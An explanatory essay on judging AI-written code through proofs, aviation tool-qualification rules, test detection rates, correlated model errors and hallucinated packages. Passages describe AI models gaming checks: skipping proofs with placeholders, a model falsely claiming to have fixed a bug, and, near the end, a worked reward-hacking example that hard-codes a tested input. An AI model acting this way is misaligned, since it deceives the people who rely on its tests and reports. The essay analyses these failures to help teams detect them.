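Developers rarely prove their programs correct, because doing so has taken a huge amount of work. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years. If models could write both the code and the proofs, many more teams could prove their programs correct, and nobody would have to trust the models.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could write code that provably met formal specifications. They collected 12,504 specifications, mostly for small programs like those in programming exercises, for use with Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny, the programmer adds hints, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats, and an automatic solver fills in most of the proof. Verus does something similar for Rust, while Lean usually needs a more detailed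 proof. Off-the-shelf models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On an easier task, where the Dafny program already existed and only the hints were missing, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

*Verina* (Ye et al., 2025), a set of 189 Lean problems, includes the harder task of writing specifications from English descriptions. The best model wrote correct code for more than 60% of the problems and good specifications for about half, but it completed fewer than 5% of the proofs on the first attempt. AI has improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

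A low success rate here is much less worrying than it would be for unchecked code. If a model can prove a given function correct in one attempt out of four, the team will need about four attempts on average and can throw the failures away. A failed proof uses time and computing power, but it doesn't put a faulty function into the payroll system.

The team does have to make sure that the proof is complete and proves the right thing. Lean has a placeholder that stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny lets an author assume a condition without proving it. Both are useful while work is in progress, but a model can use them to skip the hard part. A model that can edit the specification could also replace it with something trivial. The team therefore has to reject any proof that contains such shortcuts and keep the specification where the model can't change it.

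Companies have begun to sell products that combine AI code generation with formal proof. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* describes one that uses SPARK, a programming language designed for such proofs.

### What a specification leaves out

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it doesn't cover anything that the specification leaves out. Sorting is a good example because everybody knows what it means. A first attempt at a specification might require only that the output be in order:

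for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions that could be out of order. The proof is trivial, and any checker will rightly accept it.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't solve the problem, since the function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [0, 0, 0]. Requiring it to contain the same values isn't enough either, because [1, 3] contains every value in [3, 1, 3] but has lost one of the threes. The missing condition is that every value must appear equally often in both lists:

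for every value v, count(v, output) = count(v, input)

For a list of whole numbers, the two conditions together allow exactly one output. The smallest number has to come first, as many times as it appears in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. The only correct result for [3, 1, 3] is [1, 3, 3].

Even this specification has gaps. If it applies only when the function returns a result, a function that runs forever meets it. It also sets no time limit, so a function could try every possible arrangement of the list until it found one in order. For 20 different numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. If the program sorts customer records by city, the conditions don't determine the order of two customers in the same city, and someone may have relied on them staying in alphabetical order. The conditions also don't stop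 the function from sending a copy of the records to a stranger.

A careful author could add a condition for each of these, but only after thinking of it. People rarely specify that a sorting function shouldn't leak data, because they don't expect a colleague to write one that does. So how much a team has to specify depends partly on what it can assume about the generator. Once the code is proved to meet its specification, its origin is irrelevant to that question, but it may still be evidence about qualities that nobody specified.

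### Two older objections to proving programs correct

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs of programs could not play the role that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to students, simplified it and used it in their own work, and bad proofs tend not to survive this. Nobody would do this with the proof of a program, which is very long and dull. The three imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line package and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", which they saw little reason to believe. They also thought that the specifications of real systems would be long and complicated and would keep changing.

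One reply is that nobody needs to read the 20,000 lines, because a small checker can verify every step. The social process then applies to the checker, since many people use Lean and have good reason to report any false statement it accepts. This answers the objection about proofs fairly well, but not the one about specifications, because someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it expresses what the users want.

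Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A proof concerns abstract things, such as an algorithm or an ideal machine, but a program running on a real computer is a physical process. Whether a particular chip behaves like the ideal machine has to be tested by experiment. Fetzer concluded that a proof alone cannot guarantee what a running program will do.

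Several computer scientists replied angrily that they had never claimed otherwise. They prove that a program works *if* the machine behaves as described, just as an engineer calculates that a bridge will stand if the steel has its rated strength. This is a fair reply, but a proof can miss serious mistakes when its assumptions about the machine are wrong. For example, a binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the part that remains. Many programs computed the middle as (low + high) / 2, and Jon Bentley had published a proof of such a search. In 2006 Joshua Bloch pointed out that the sum overflows in lists of more than about a billion entries. The proof missed this because it treated integers as unlimited, while the computer's integers have a maximum size. Bloch's own version, which had the same bug, had been in Java's standard library for about nine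 years.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in three systems with machine-checked proofs. All 16 bugs they reported came from false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly about how the proved parts connect to the rest of the software. Fetzer's objection is a reason to test programs even after proving them correct, and it applies equally to code by people and code by models.

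### Facts about the code's history

Some questions about a program concern its origin rather than what it does. Suppose two files are identical, so no test or proof could distinguish them, but one programmer wrote the first from scratch and another copied the second from a project under the GNU General Public License. This licence requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to offer the source under the same terms. Only the second file comes with that obligation, because copyright law generally forbids copying but not independent creation.

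A developer can search for matching code, but the result is only evidence about whether the code was copied. A match of eight obvious lines means little because there are few ways to write them, while a match of 300 lines with the same misspelled comment is strong evidence of copying. Finding no match doesn't rule out copying, since the original may be in a private codebase.

The model that wrote the code matters directly when copyright is at issue. A person may be able to show that they never saw the original code, but a model trained on a large share of the world's public code may well have processed it, and providers rarely publish their full training data. The provider's promises can matter too. Since 2023, Microsoft has offered to defend customers of its paid Copilot products against copyright claims if they use the built-in filters.

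Ownership of code can also depend on its origin. In March 2025 a US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. A company that wants to stop competitors from copying its code may therefore need to know which parts people wrote, however well the code works.

### How aviation made the idea a rule

Aviation regulators apply a version of the argument from irrelevance to software tools. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the DO-178C standard as one way to show that aircraft software is safe enough (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017, listed as active). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives very similar guidance in *AMC 20-115D* (2017). A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means formally showing that a tool is trustworthy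 enough for a stated use.

Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a company has to qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required step, unless someone independently verifies the tool's output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2020) points out that compilers usually need no qualification because the company tests the finished program. Aircraft makers therefore don't have to decide whether a compiler's reputation is good enough.

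For the remaining tools, DO-178C has three criteria, based on the harm that a mistake could do:

- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could introduce an error. An example is a code generator that turns design diagrams into source code.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool checks something and could miss an error, and the company also uses the result to justify skipping or reducing a different step. An example is a proof tool whose results replace some of the tests.
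- **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but the company relies on it only for the check it performs. An example is a tool that checks whether code follows the project's style rules.

The tool qualification level (TQL) ranges from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. It depends on the criterion and the software level, which is based on how bad a failure would be.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
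|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 for the most critical software because DO-178C relies on several checks in a row to catch errors. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that using a tool under criterion 2 effectively removes one of those checks.

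A tool at TQL-1 must meet 76 objectives, but one at TQL-5 must meet only 14. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are at TQL-5, where a company needs no documents about the tool's development. It only has to state what the tool must do and show that the tool does it. At TQL-4, as Pothon notes, the company also needs a description of everything the tool can do and some detail about its architecture. So when nobody verifies a tool's output, the rules require some knowledge of how the tool works if it writes part of the software at levels A to D, or if its results replace another step at level A or B.

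### Why checked output earns less credit

Qualifying a code generator takes a lot of work, and a company could check the output instead. But Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, explains that the two options don't earn the same certification credit, which is the regulator's agreement to accept a tool's work in place of a required step.

To qualify a generator, someone runs it on a representative set of inputs and tests whether the resulting code does what each input requires. These tests provide evidence about all the code the generator will later produce from similar inputs, so a company can ask to skip some of the tests on each new program. An unqualified generator has not been tested this way, so the company still has to do all the testing. Checking the source code counts only toward the required source-code checks.

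A developer who checks all the generated code doesn't need to know anything about the generator, but good evidence about the generator can justify checking less. Whether gathering that evidence takes less work than checking everything depends on how often the company will use the generator and how much the generator changes. The FAA expects a company to analyse the impact of any change to a qualified tool or its operating environment, so qualifying a tool that changed every few months would save much less work.

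Checking the output can also be hard. Pothon considers a company that generates the code twice, with two different generators, and compares the results automatically. The first generator then needs no qualification, and the second generator and the comparison tool may together need only TQL-5, even for software at level A. This has worked for simple output such as configuration files. For source code that implements a complex design, companies usually need several tools and human review as well. Two matching programs may both break the project's coding rules, and reading source code is a poor way to determine a program's memory use or worst-case running time.

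### When the generator and the checker share a mistake

A check is much less useful if the generator and the checker tend to make the same mistakes. DO-330 therefore calls for "common cause avoidance" when a qualified tool verifies the output of an unqualified one. A common cause is a single source of error that affects both the code and the check on it. Pothon quotes two ways to avoid one. Separate people can develop the two tools in separate projects, or the checker can use a different technical method. For example, someone who solved 3x + 4 = 19 and got x = 5 can check the answer by substituting 5 into the equation instead of solving it again.

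Suppose a generator makes a mistake in 1% of programs and a checker misses 2% of faulty programs. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, 0.02% of all programs are faulty and still pass. Now suppose half of the generator's mistakes come from a library the checker also uses, so the checker misses all of those. The share rises to 0.5% + (0.5% × 2%) = 0.51%, about 25 times as much, although each tool may look as good as before in separate tests.

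Pothon thinks two tools that share a library are not different enough. Even two tools written in the same programming language may not be, because they may depend on the same compiler. This is one consultant's opinion, published after the Forum for Aeronautical Software failed to agree on the subject.

By that standard, two copies of the same language model would clearly fail. Two models from different companies would also be doubtful, because they were probably trained on much of the same public code. The three models that translated the C function the same way, without mentioning the problem with very large numbers, show how this can happen. When one model writes both the code and its tests, its interpretation of the request is another common cause of error. If it treats rounding each share as a fair way to split a bill, it may write a test that expects three shares of $3.33 for a $10.00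 bill.

A proof checker works so differently from a language model that the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. But if the model also wrote the specification, the specification and the code can contain the same misunderstanding, and the checker will still accept the proof. A person who reads and approves the specification provides an independent check on it, which the proof checker can't do.

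### Language models under the aviation rules

EASA has applied the same principle to AI-based tools. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, it wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification" (EASA, 2026). If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The FAA's 2017 circular doesn't mention language models, but DO-178C's criteria don't depend on the kind of tool.

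A model that writes source code for an aircraft would fall under criterion 1, but a company can use the code without qualifying the model if it verifies the code as DO-178C requires. Qualifying the model looks very difficult. A company could hardly list everything a general-purpose model can do, as TQL-4 requires, and for level A software, the model would have to meet the stricter TQL-1.

Qualifying a model as a checker might be more realistic, since TQL-5 treats the tool as a black box. The company would still have to state which errors the model must detect and show that it detects them. A second model that reviews the first one's code therefore earns no credit until someone qualifies it. Adding more unqualified reviewers doesn't change that, a general rule Pothon writes as "n x 0 = 0 for any n". In *AI-Based Tooling*, presented at an industry workshop, Charrier (2026) asked whether an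 AI tool could earn credit without any human involvement, given that its results are probabilistic.

Human checks have their own weaknesses. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) analyses using language models to build safety-critical systems and warns of both over-reliance on the models and unwarranted rejection of them. An engineer who approves a model's code because it looks professional hasn't verified it in the sense DO-178C requires.

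More specific guidance is coming, but much of it concerns AI inside aircraft and other aviation systems, not the tools that write their code. In November 2025, EASA proposed rules on trustworthy AI that leave generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026, the agency released a further concept paper for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* does list "Trustworthy AI tools" among the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. Outside aviation, ISO 22440, a draft international standard on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

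## What the origin of code tells when the checks are incomplete

Few teams outside aviation check their code as thoroughly as DO-178C requires, and hardly any prove it correct. Most teams run some tests, perhaps read the changes, and ship what passes. Some faulty programs pass these checks, so the origin of a program is still evidence about whether it works.

### How much a passed test proves

Let p be the chance that a program from a given generator is faulty, and d the detection rate, the share of faulty programs that a given set of checks catches. If correct programs always pass, then

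P(faulty given pass) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose a team gets 1,000 functions from each of two models, and 200 in each batch are faulty, so p is 0.2. The team's tests catch 90% of the first model's faulty functions, which leaves 20 faulty functions among the 820 that pass, or 2.4%. The same tests catch only 40% of the second model's faulty functions, so 120 of the 920 that pass are faulty, or 13%. A third model might write only 50 faulty functions in 1,000, a quarter as many as the first, but if the tests catch just 40% of those, 3.1% of its passing functions are faulty, a higher share than the first model's.

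As the detection rate d approaches 1, the faulty share falls to zero whatever p is, so the code's origin stops mattering, as it does with a valid proof. At any lower detection rate, the faulty share depends on both p and d, and both depend on the generator. Developers easily overlook that d depends on the generator, because they tend to think of the detection rate as a property of their tests alone.

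### Where the detection rate comes from

Testers know from experience that people tend to make mistakes at the ends of loops, at zero, with empty lists and around dates, so they choose many of their test inputs to cover those cases. How well the same tests work on a model's code depends on whether the model makes mistakes in the same places.

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed it in 1978. A tester takes a program that seems correct, makes many copies, called mutants, with one small change in each, and runs the tests on every mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

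The correct bill-splitting function, for example, might number the people from 0 and charge person i an extra cent if i < r, where r is the remainder in cents. One mutant replaces < with ≤, so one person too many pays the extra cent. Another subtracts the extra cent instead of adding it. A test that splits $9.00 among three people catches the first mutant, because the shares now add up to $9.01. It misses the second, because r is 0 and nobody's share changes. The mutation score is 50%, and adding a test that splits $10.00 three ways raises it to 100%.

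Mutation testing relies on the competent programmer hypothesis, that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults resemble small slips. It also assumes that tests which catch small faults will catch most of the bigger ones. Both are assumptions about people, and a model might get the arithmetic right but add a fallback that nobody asked for, such as returning shares of zero whenever the total arrives as text with a comma in it. Mutants of the correct function don't contain that fallback, so tests could catch every mutant without trying a total that has a comma.

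Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, graded their tests for 224 programming problems by mutation score, the share of deliberately altered programs (mutants) that the tests catch. The average was 86%, which is high given that some mutants behave exactly like the original and no test could catch them. But they made the mutants from human-written solutions and then used the tests on model-written programs, so the score doesn't measure what share of the models' faults the tests caught.

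Tests can also miss faults that are odd by human standards. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 212 changes, which showed that a model's patch can pass a project's tests and still be wrong. In one case, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged but said confidently that it had fixed the bug. If a project's tests missed a bug the first time, they will pass the unchanged code again.

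### The argument for knowing the mechanism

Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, argues that developers should treat code by models differently from code by people because the two go wrong for different reasons. An "architecture of error" is the set of causes inside a generator that produce its characteristic failures. People make mistakes because they get tired, forget things, misunderstand each other or stick to a favourite method. Models make them because they continue statistical patterns from their training data, can use only a limited amount of text at once, and draw their output at random. If a faulty script had replaced every `cout` in the C++ training files with Python's `print`, for instance, the model would write broken C++ again and again. The argument has four steps:

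1. Mistakes by people and mistakes by models have different causes.
2. Different causes produce different patterns of failure, even when single mistakes look alike.
3. Developers designed their usual checks around human failures.
4. So they need other checks for a model's code, and should base their trust in it on an awareness of how models work.

Chacón Sartori calls this understanding of the mechanism "indispensable". But models don't always fail differently from people. A tired person and a model that copies a common pattern can both write ≤ for <. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) gives a reason why models' bugs often overlap with common human ones, which is that models learned from human code, including its mistakes. If the failures do differ, developers could find that out by counting them, without knowing the causes.

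Some of the paper's claims about what models can't do also no longer hold for newer models. One is that models have no means of signalling "I don't know". In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), the weaker of two small models refused 60% of the prompts designed to bait it directly into using made-up software packages. Another is that a model cannot recognise its own failures unless a person has defined them. Agents now routinely recognise failures that nobody has defined for them. In the codebase examined in *Between the Commits* (2026), which was written entirely by AI, 15 of 105 rounds of code writing introduced an error that, according to the log, was found and fixed before the code was committed. A third claim, that models mainly interpolate within their training data, was already doubtful in 2025, when Google's AlphaEvolve, which the paper discusses, used models to discover new algorithms. It is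 not a safe assumption about current models.

Chacón Sartori expected the objection that progress would make the framework outdated, and replied that its four headings (semantic coherence, security, the limits of a generator's knowledge, and control over its output) will stay useful even if the particular errors change. This may be true, but a developer still can't work out from the headings what to test.

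### How the faults of models and people compare

Earlier research found mixed evidence on whether models make the same mistakes as people. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study in which Codex, an early OpenAI model, made many of the mistakes people make, and another that listed ten bug patterns unlike those in human code. Assunção (2025) used static analysis to compare model and human code in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* and found fewer bugs in the models' code overall, though on competition-level problems it sometimes had structural faults that the human solutions lacked.

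The largest comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from public projects, had several models write each function again from its description, and ran the same static analysis tools on all the versions. The main models, which include GPT-3.5, are now old. Their functions were about half as long as the human ones and more similar to one another.

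Human and AI-generated code drew different kinds of warnings. In Python, the most common warning about human code was for using parts of an object that are meant to be internal. The models' typical fault was declaring an input and never using it, which one model did 213,000 times and people did 27,000 times. GPT-3.5's Python code had 13,419 places where an attacker might be able to insert operating-system commands, compared with 2,243 in the human code. In C, human code had 13,565 high-severity security findings, more than any model's, mainly because of buffer overflows, but the models produced more race conditions, which are faults that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order.

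Ordinary tests tend to miss command injection and race conditions, because the program works as long as the input is harmless and the timing is normal. If a model makes more of these errors than a person does and fewer of the errors that tests catch, it can have both a lower p and a lower d.

Improta and colleagues then gave 600 of the harder tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. The figures are the shares of tasks with at least one finding.

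| Language | Author | Any defect | Any security finding | High-severity finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Human | 62.0% | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Python | Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.0% | 28.0% | 7.5% |
| Java | Human | 57.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Java | Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% |
| C | Human | 72.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| C | Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.5% | 46.5% | 14.0% |

The newer model's defects had become similar to those in human code, with 933 in total against 947. Security findings were still more frequent in the model's code. The difference was clear in Python, borderline significant in C, and not significant in Java. The comparison probably favors people somewhat, because the researchers chose tasks on which older models had done badly. Code that triggers a static analysis warning may still work, and nobody ran either version to check.

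Models also differ from one another in the mix of bugs they produce. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that control-flow mistakes made up 48% of GPT-4o's bugs in Java but 21% of the bugs from OpenCoder-8B, a smaller model.

Studies of real projects are more reassuring. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports no increased risk of defects from agents' pull requests, and the share linked to later bugs fell over time. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), code from five agents had about as many suspicious security patterns per line as code from human developers. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, according to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026).

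These are good results, but much of this code had already passed tests or review. The studies therefore come closer to measuring P(faulty given pass) than p, and a poor generator with a careful reviewer could produce the same figures as a good generator with a careless reviewer. A team that stopped reviewing its agents' code because of these results would be changing the process that produced them. Reverts also happen only if somebody notices the problem, which may take years for a security hole.

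### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes tell a developer to install a package (a downloadable library) that doesn't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming questions to each of five recent models and checked the package names in their answers against PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so most of the improvement has been in open models.

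If nobody has registered an invented package name, the installation fails and the developer notices at once. But anyone can register an unused name for free. In an attack called slopsquatting, somebody registers a name that models tend to invent and uploads malicious code under it, so the installation succeeds. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so one registration could reach the users of several companies' models. People registered about 1% of all the invented names within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries have since removed.

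*Names Can Hurt* found that half the package names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A check that only tests whether a package exists would miss all of these. So its detection rate can fall when someone registers another invented name, even if the model and the tests stay the same.

Some of these mistakes resemble human ones. Of the 104 shared names, 54 were one character away from a real package, and attackers have exploited human typing errors of that sort for over a decade. Churilov also tested models without tools, and an agent that looks packages up before using them should get fewer names wrong.

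### When the code and its tests share a mistake

When one model writes both the code and its tests, a misreading can enter both, which is the kind of common cause that aviation's rules try to avoid. Suppose again that 20% of programs are faulty. Half of the faults come from a misreading that the tests share, so the tests never catch them, and the tests catch 90% of the rest. The detection rate is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the share of passing programs that are faulty is

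(0.2 × 0.55) / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8) = 12%

Better tests of the same kind would hardly help. Even if the tests caught every fault that wasn't shared, 11% of the passing programs would still be faulty.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's code affects its tests. They had five models solve programming tasks, kept some of the wrong solutions, and asked the same models to write tests. The model wrote the tests either in the same conversation, with its faulty code in view, or in a new one with only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

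Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught 25%. All five models did better without the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to question their own tests didn't close the gap. When asked to question its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but caught fewer faults.

A team would not have seen the problem in its usual reports, because the tests ran more than 90% of the lines of code in nearly every arrangement. Tests written with the code in view often used an input on which the program went wrong, but many of them seem to have expected the wrong answer.

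Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues left out programs that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the hardest fault for each task. Detection rates for ordinary faults should be higher. Comparing the two arrangements is more informative than either rate alone, and it suggests that having the tests written in a separate session that has never been given the code is an easy precaution.

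A separate session can still misread a vague request in the same way. According to *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), when a request doesn't specify the behaviour, a model writing tests has to guess, and it either omits the case or invents an expected result. Giving it a short numbered list of rules and turning each rule into a test raised bug detection and reduced false alarms. For the bill, one rule would be that the shares must add up to the total.

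A project's history makes it hard to tell how often code and tests share a mistake. In *Between the Commits*, 8 of the 15 errors were in the tests, 4 were in the code, and 3 were failures to update the tests after a correct change. All 15 were found because a test failed. If the agent had put the same misreading into both the code and the test, the test would have passed and the error would not have appeared in the log.

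### Whether separate authors make separate mistakes

A team could also have one model write the code and another write the tests, or have several models write the same program and compare the results, which engineers call N-version programming. How much this helps depends on whether the models' mistakes are independent. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million, so a majority vote will almost always be right.

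Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities worked separately from the same specification, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

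Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test of 200 random inputs. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The joint failures included programs written by different companies' AI and programs in different languages.

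Most of the faulty programs made a similar mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle with a radius of 6.

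Students in the 1980s and agents in 2026 thus both had trouble with the geometry. This is a reason not to distinguish too sharply between human and artificial error, because some mistakes come from hard or unclear parts of the task, and any author can make them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per program to 131 per group of three. But a single bad program accounted for over half of the 387 average. It failed 10,469 times, and any two better programs could outvote it. Faults that several programs shared were harder to remove, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

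Nogueira and colleagues found the same with twelve models. They compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, the expected number of shared failures is 6 × 5 / 30 = 1. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, and on edge cases 72% did. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

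These were self-contained problems chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard, so the rates won't carry over to other work. But a team that wants a second opinion should probably use a different company's model, and still expect the two models to make some of the same mistakes.

### A bound that ignores the origin

Someone might reply that enough testing makes all this unnecessary. Suppose a program fails on a fraction f of the inputs it meets in real use. (This is different from p, the chance that a program has a fault at all.) The chance that the program passes n tests drawn at random from real use is (1 − f)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n passes and no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, without knowing who or what wrote the program.

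For example, the entry test used by Ron and colleagues required programs to pass 200 random inputs, which supports an upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, on the failure rate. The worst program they admitted later failed 1.05% of a million inputs, which is within the bound. A program with that failure rate has about a 12% chance of passing 200 tests, so it isn't surprising that one got through.

A company could test a new payroll program on 1,000 payslips drawn at random from its records and compare the results with the correct amounts. If they all match, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If the company has 5,000 employees, that would still allow up to 15 wrong payslips a month.

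The bound holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use, so tests that a developer or a model picked don't count towards n, however many there are. Future use must also resemble the use that the sample came from. A sample of payslips from March to December, for example, contains no 29 February. Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so the bound gives very little assurance against security holes.

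The expected answers also have to be right. If the model that wrote the payroll program also worked out the expected amounts, and misread the same tax rule both times, a thousand passes would not show that the program is correct. Finally, the program must stay the same. If a test fails and the developer or agent fixes the fault, the count of passes starts again, with new tests. This is awkward for teams whose agents change the code every day.

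Even when all the conditions hold, 95% confidence means only that a program worse than the bound would pass less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a program that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a generator wrote only programs that fail on 2% of inputs, about 1.8% of them would pass 200 tests, and all of those would be worse than the bound. To calculate the chance that a particular program is good, one needs to know how often the generator writes bad ones, so the origin matters again.

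The reply works best when failures do little harm and there are many known right answers to test against, as when a new program replaces a trusted old one. It works badly for rare disasters, because showing that a program fails less than once in a million uses would take three million successful tests.

### Whether the useful knowledge is about causes or frequencies

The calculations above use only frequencies. A team needs to know how often the generator writes faulty programs, how many of those its own tests catch, and how many faults the code and the tests share. If it knows these for the task at hand, knowing why the model makes mistakes adds nothing to the estimate for the next program. So the argument from incomplete checks shows why a team needs to know a model's error profile and how well the tests match it, but not that the team must understand the mechanism behind the errors.

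Knowing in general how language models work is also a poor way to predict how often their code will be wrong. Nogueira and colleagues compared models that all generate text token by token, but among the programs that passed a basic screen, the share that were fully correct ranged from less than 30% for the weakest model to 80% for the best.

Causal explanations have often come after the results. In 2024, researchers found that models invented more package names in JavaScript than in Python, and attributed this to the size and disorder of npm. In 2026, Churilov found the opposite in all five models, and suggested that Python's naming habits are less consistent. Both explanations are plausible, but a developer could not have used either to predict which language would have more invented names. Claude Haiku 4.5 also invented fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier version of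 Churilov's paper attributed this partly to Haiku's extended reasoning, but Churilov later checked the code and found that neither model had used it.

Knowing the mechanism was more useful in the study of tests. Konstantinou and colleagues expected faulty code to bias the tests because a model's output depends on all the text before it, and they found this bias in all five models. A developer who knew only that mechanism could have decided to hide the code from the model writing the tests. But a developer who had noticed that people are bad at proofreading their own work could have made the same decision, and it took an experiment to measure the size of the effect.

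The best case for knowing something about what causes a model's errors is that a team's record of them is incomplete, because it contains only the faults that checks or users have found. When the code and the tests share a mistake, the fault may not enter the record until it has done harm, and until then the model will look better than it is. Knowing how models work or how companies train them, for example that training rewards models for passing tests, may be the only early warning of such faults.

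## Faults that are likely to pass the checks because of how the model was trained

Ordinary mistakes, such as typing ≤ for <, are about as likely in lines that the tests cover as in lines that they don't. But some faults pass the tests because of how they came about. Training can produce such faults unintentionally, and people can also plant them on purpose.

### How rewarding passed tests can favour bad code

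Suppose a model in training gets the bill-splitting task with two tests. Splitting $9.00 among three people must give three shares of $3.00, and splitting $10.00 must give $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33. One attempt works out the remainder and shares out the extra cents correctly. Another attempt looks like this:

```
def split(total, n):
    if total == 1000 and n == 3:
        return [334, 333, 333]
    return [total // n] * n
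```

This program returns the expected answer for the tested bill of $10.00 and rounds down for every other bill. It passes both tests but splits $10.01 into three shares of $3.33, losing two cents. Both attempts earn a reward of 1, so training makes both more likely. Getting a high score without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

On hard tasks, training can even favour the bad program. Say that 99% of a model's attempts are genuine and 60% of those pass, while the other 1% special-case the tests and always pass. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, the company keeps the attempts that passed and trains the model to produce more like them. After one round, the share of special-casing is

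(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.6) = 1.7%

Each round multiplies the odds of special-casing by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If genuine attempts still pass 60% of the time, special-casing makes up 63% of attempts after ten rounds. In practice, genuine attempts improve during training, and once they always pass, special-casing has no advantage. The advantage is therefore largest on tasks the model can't yet solve. A company can also reduce the advantage by adding tests that catch special-casing.

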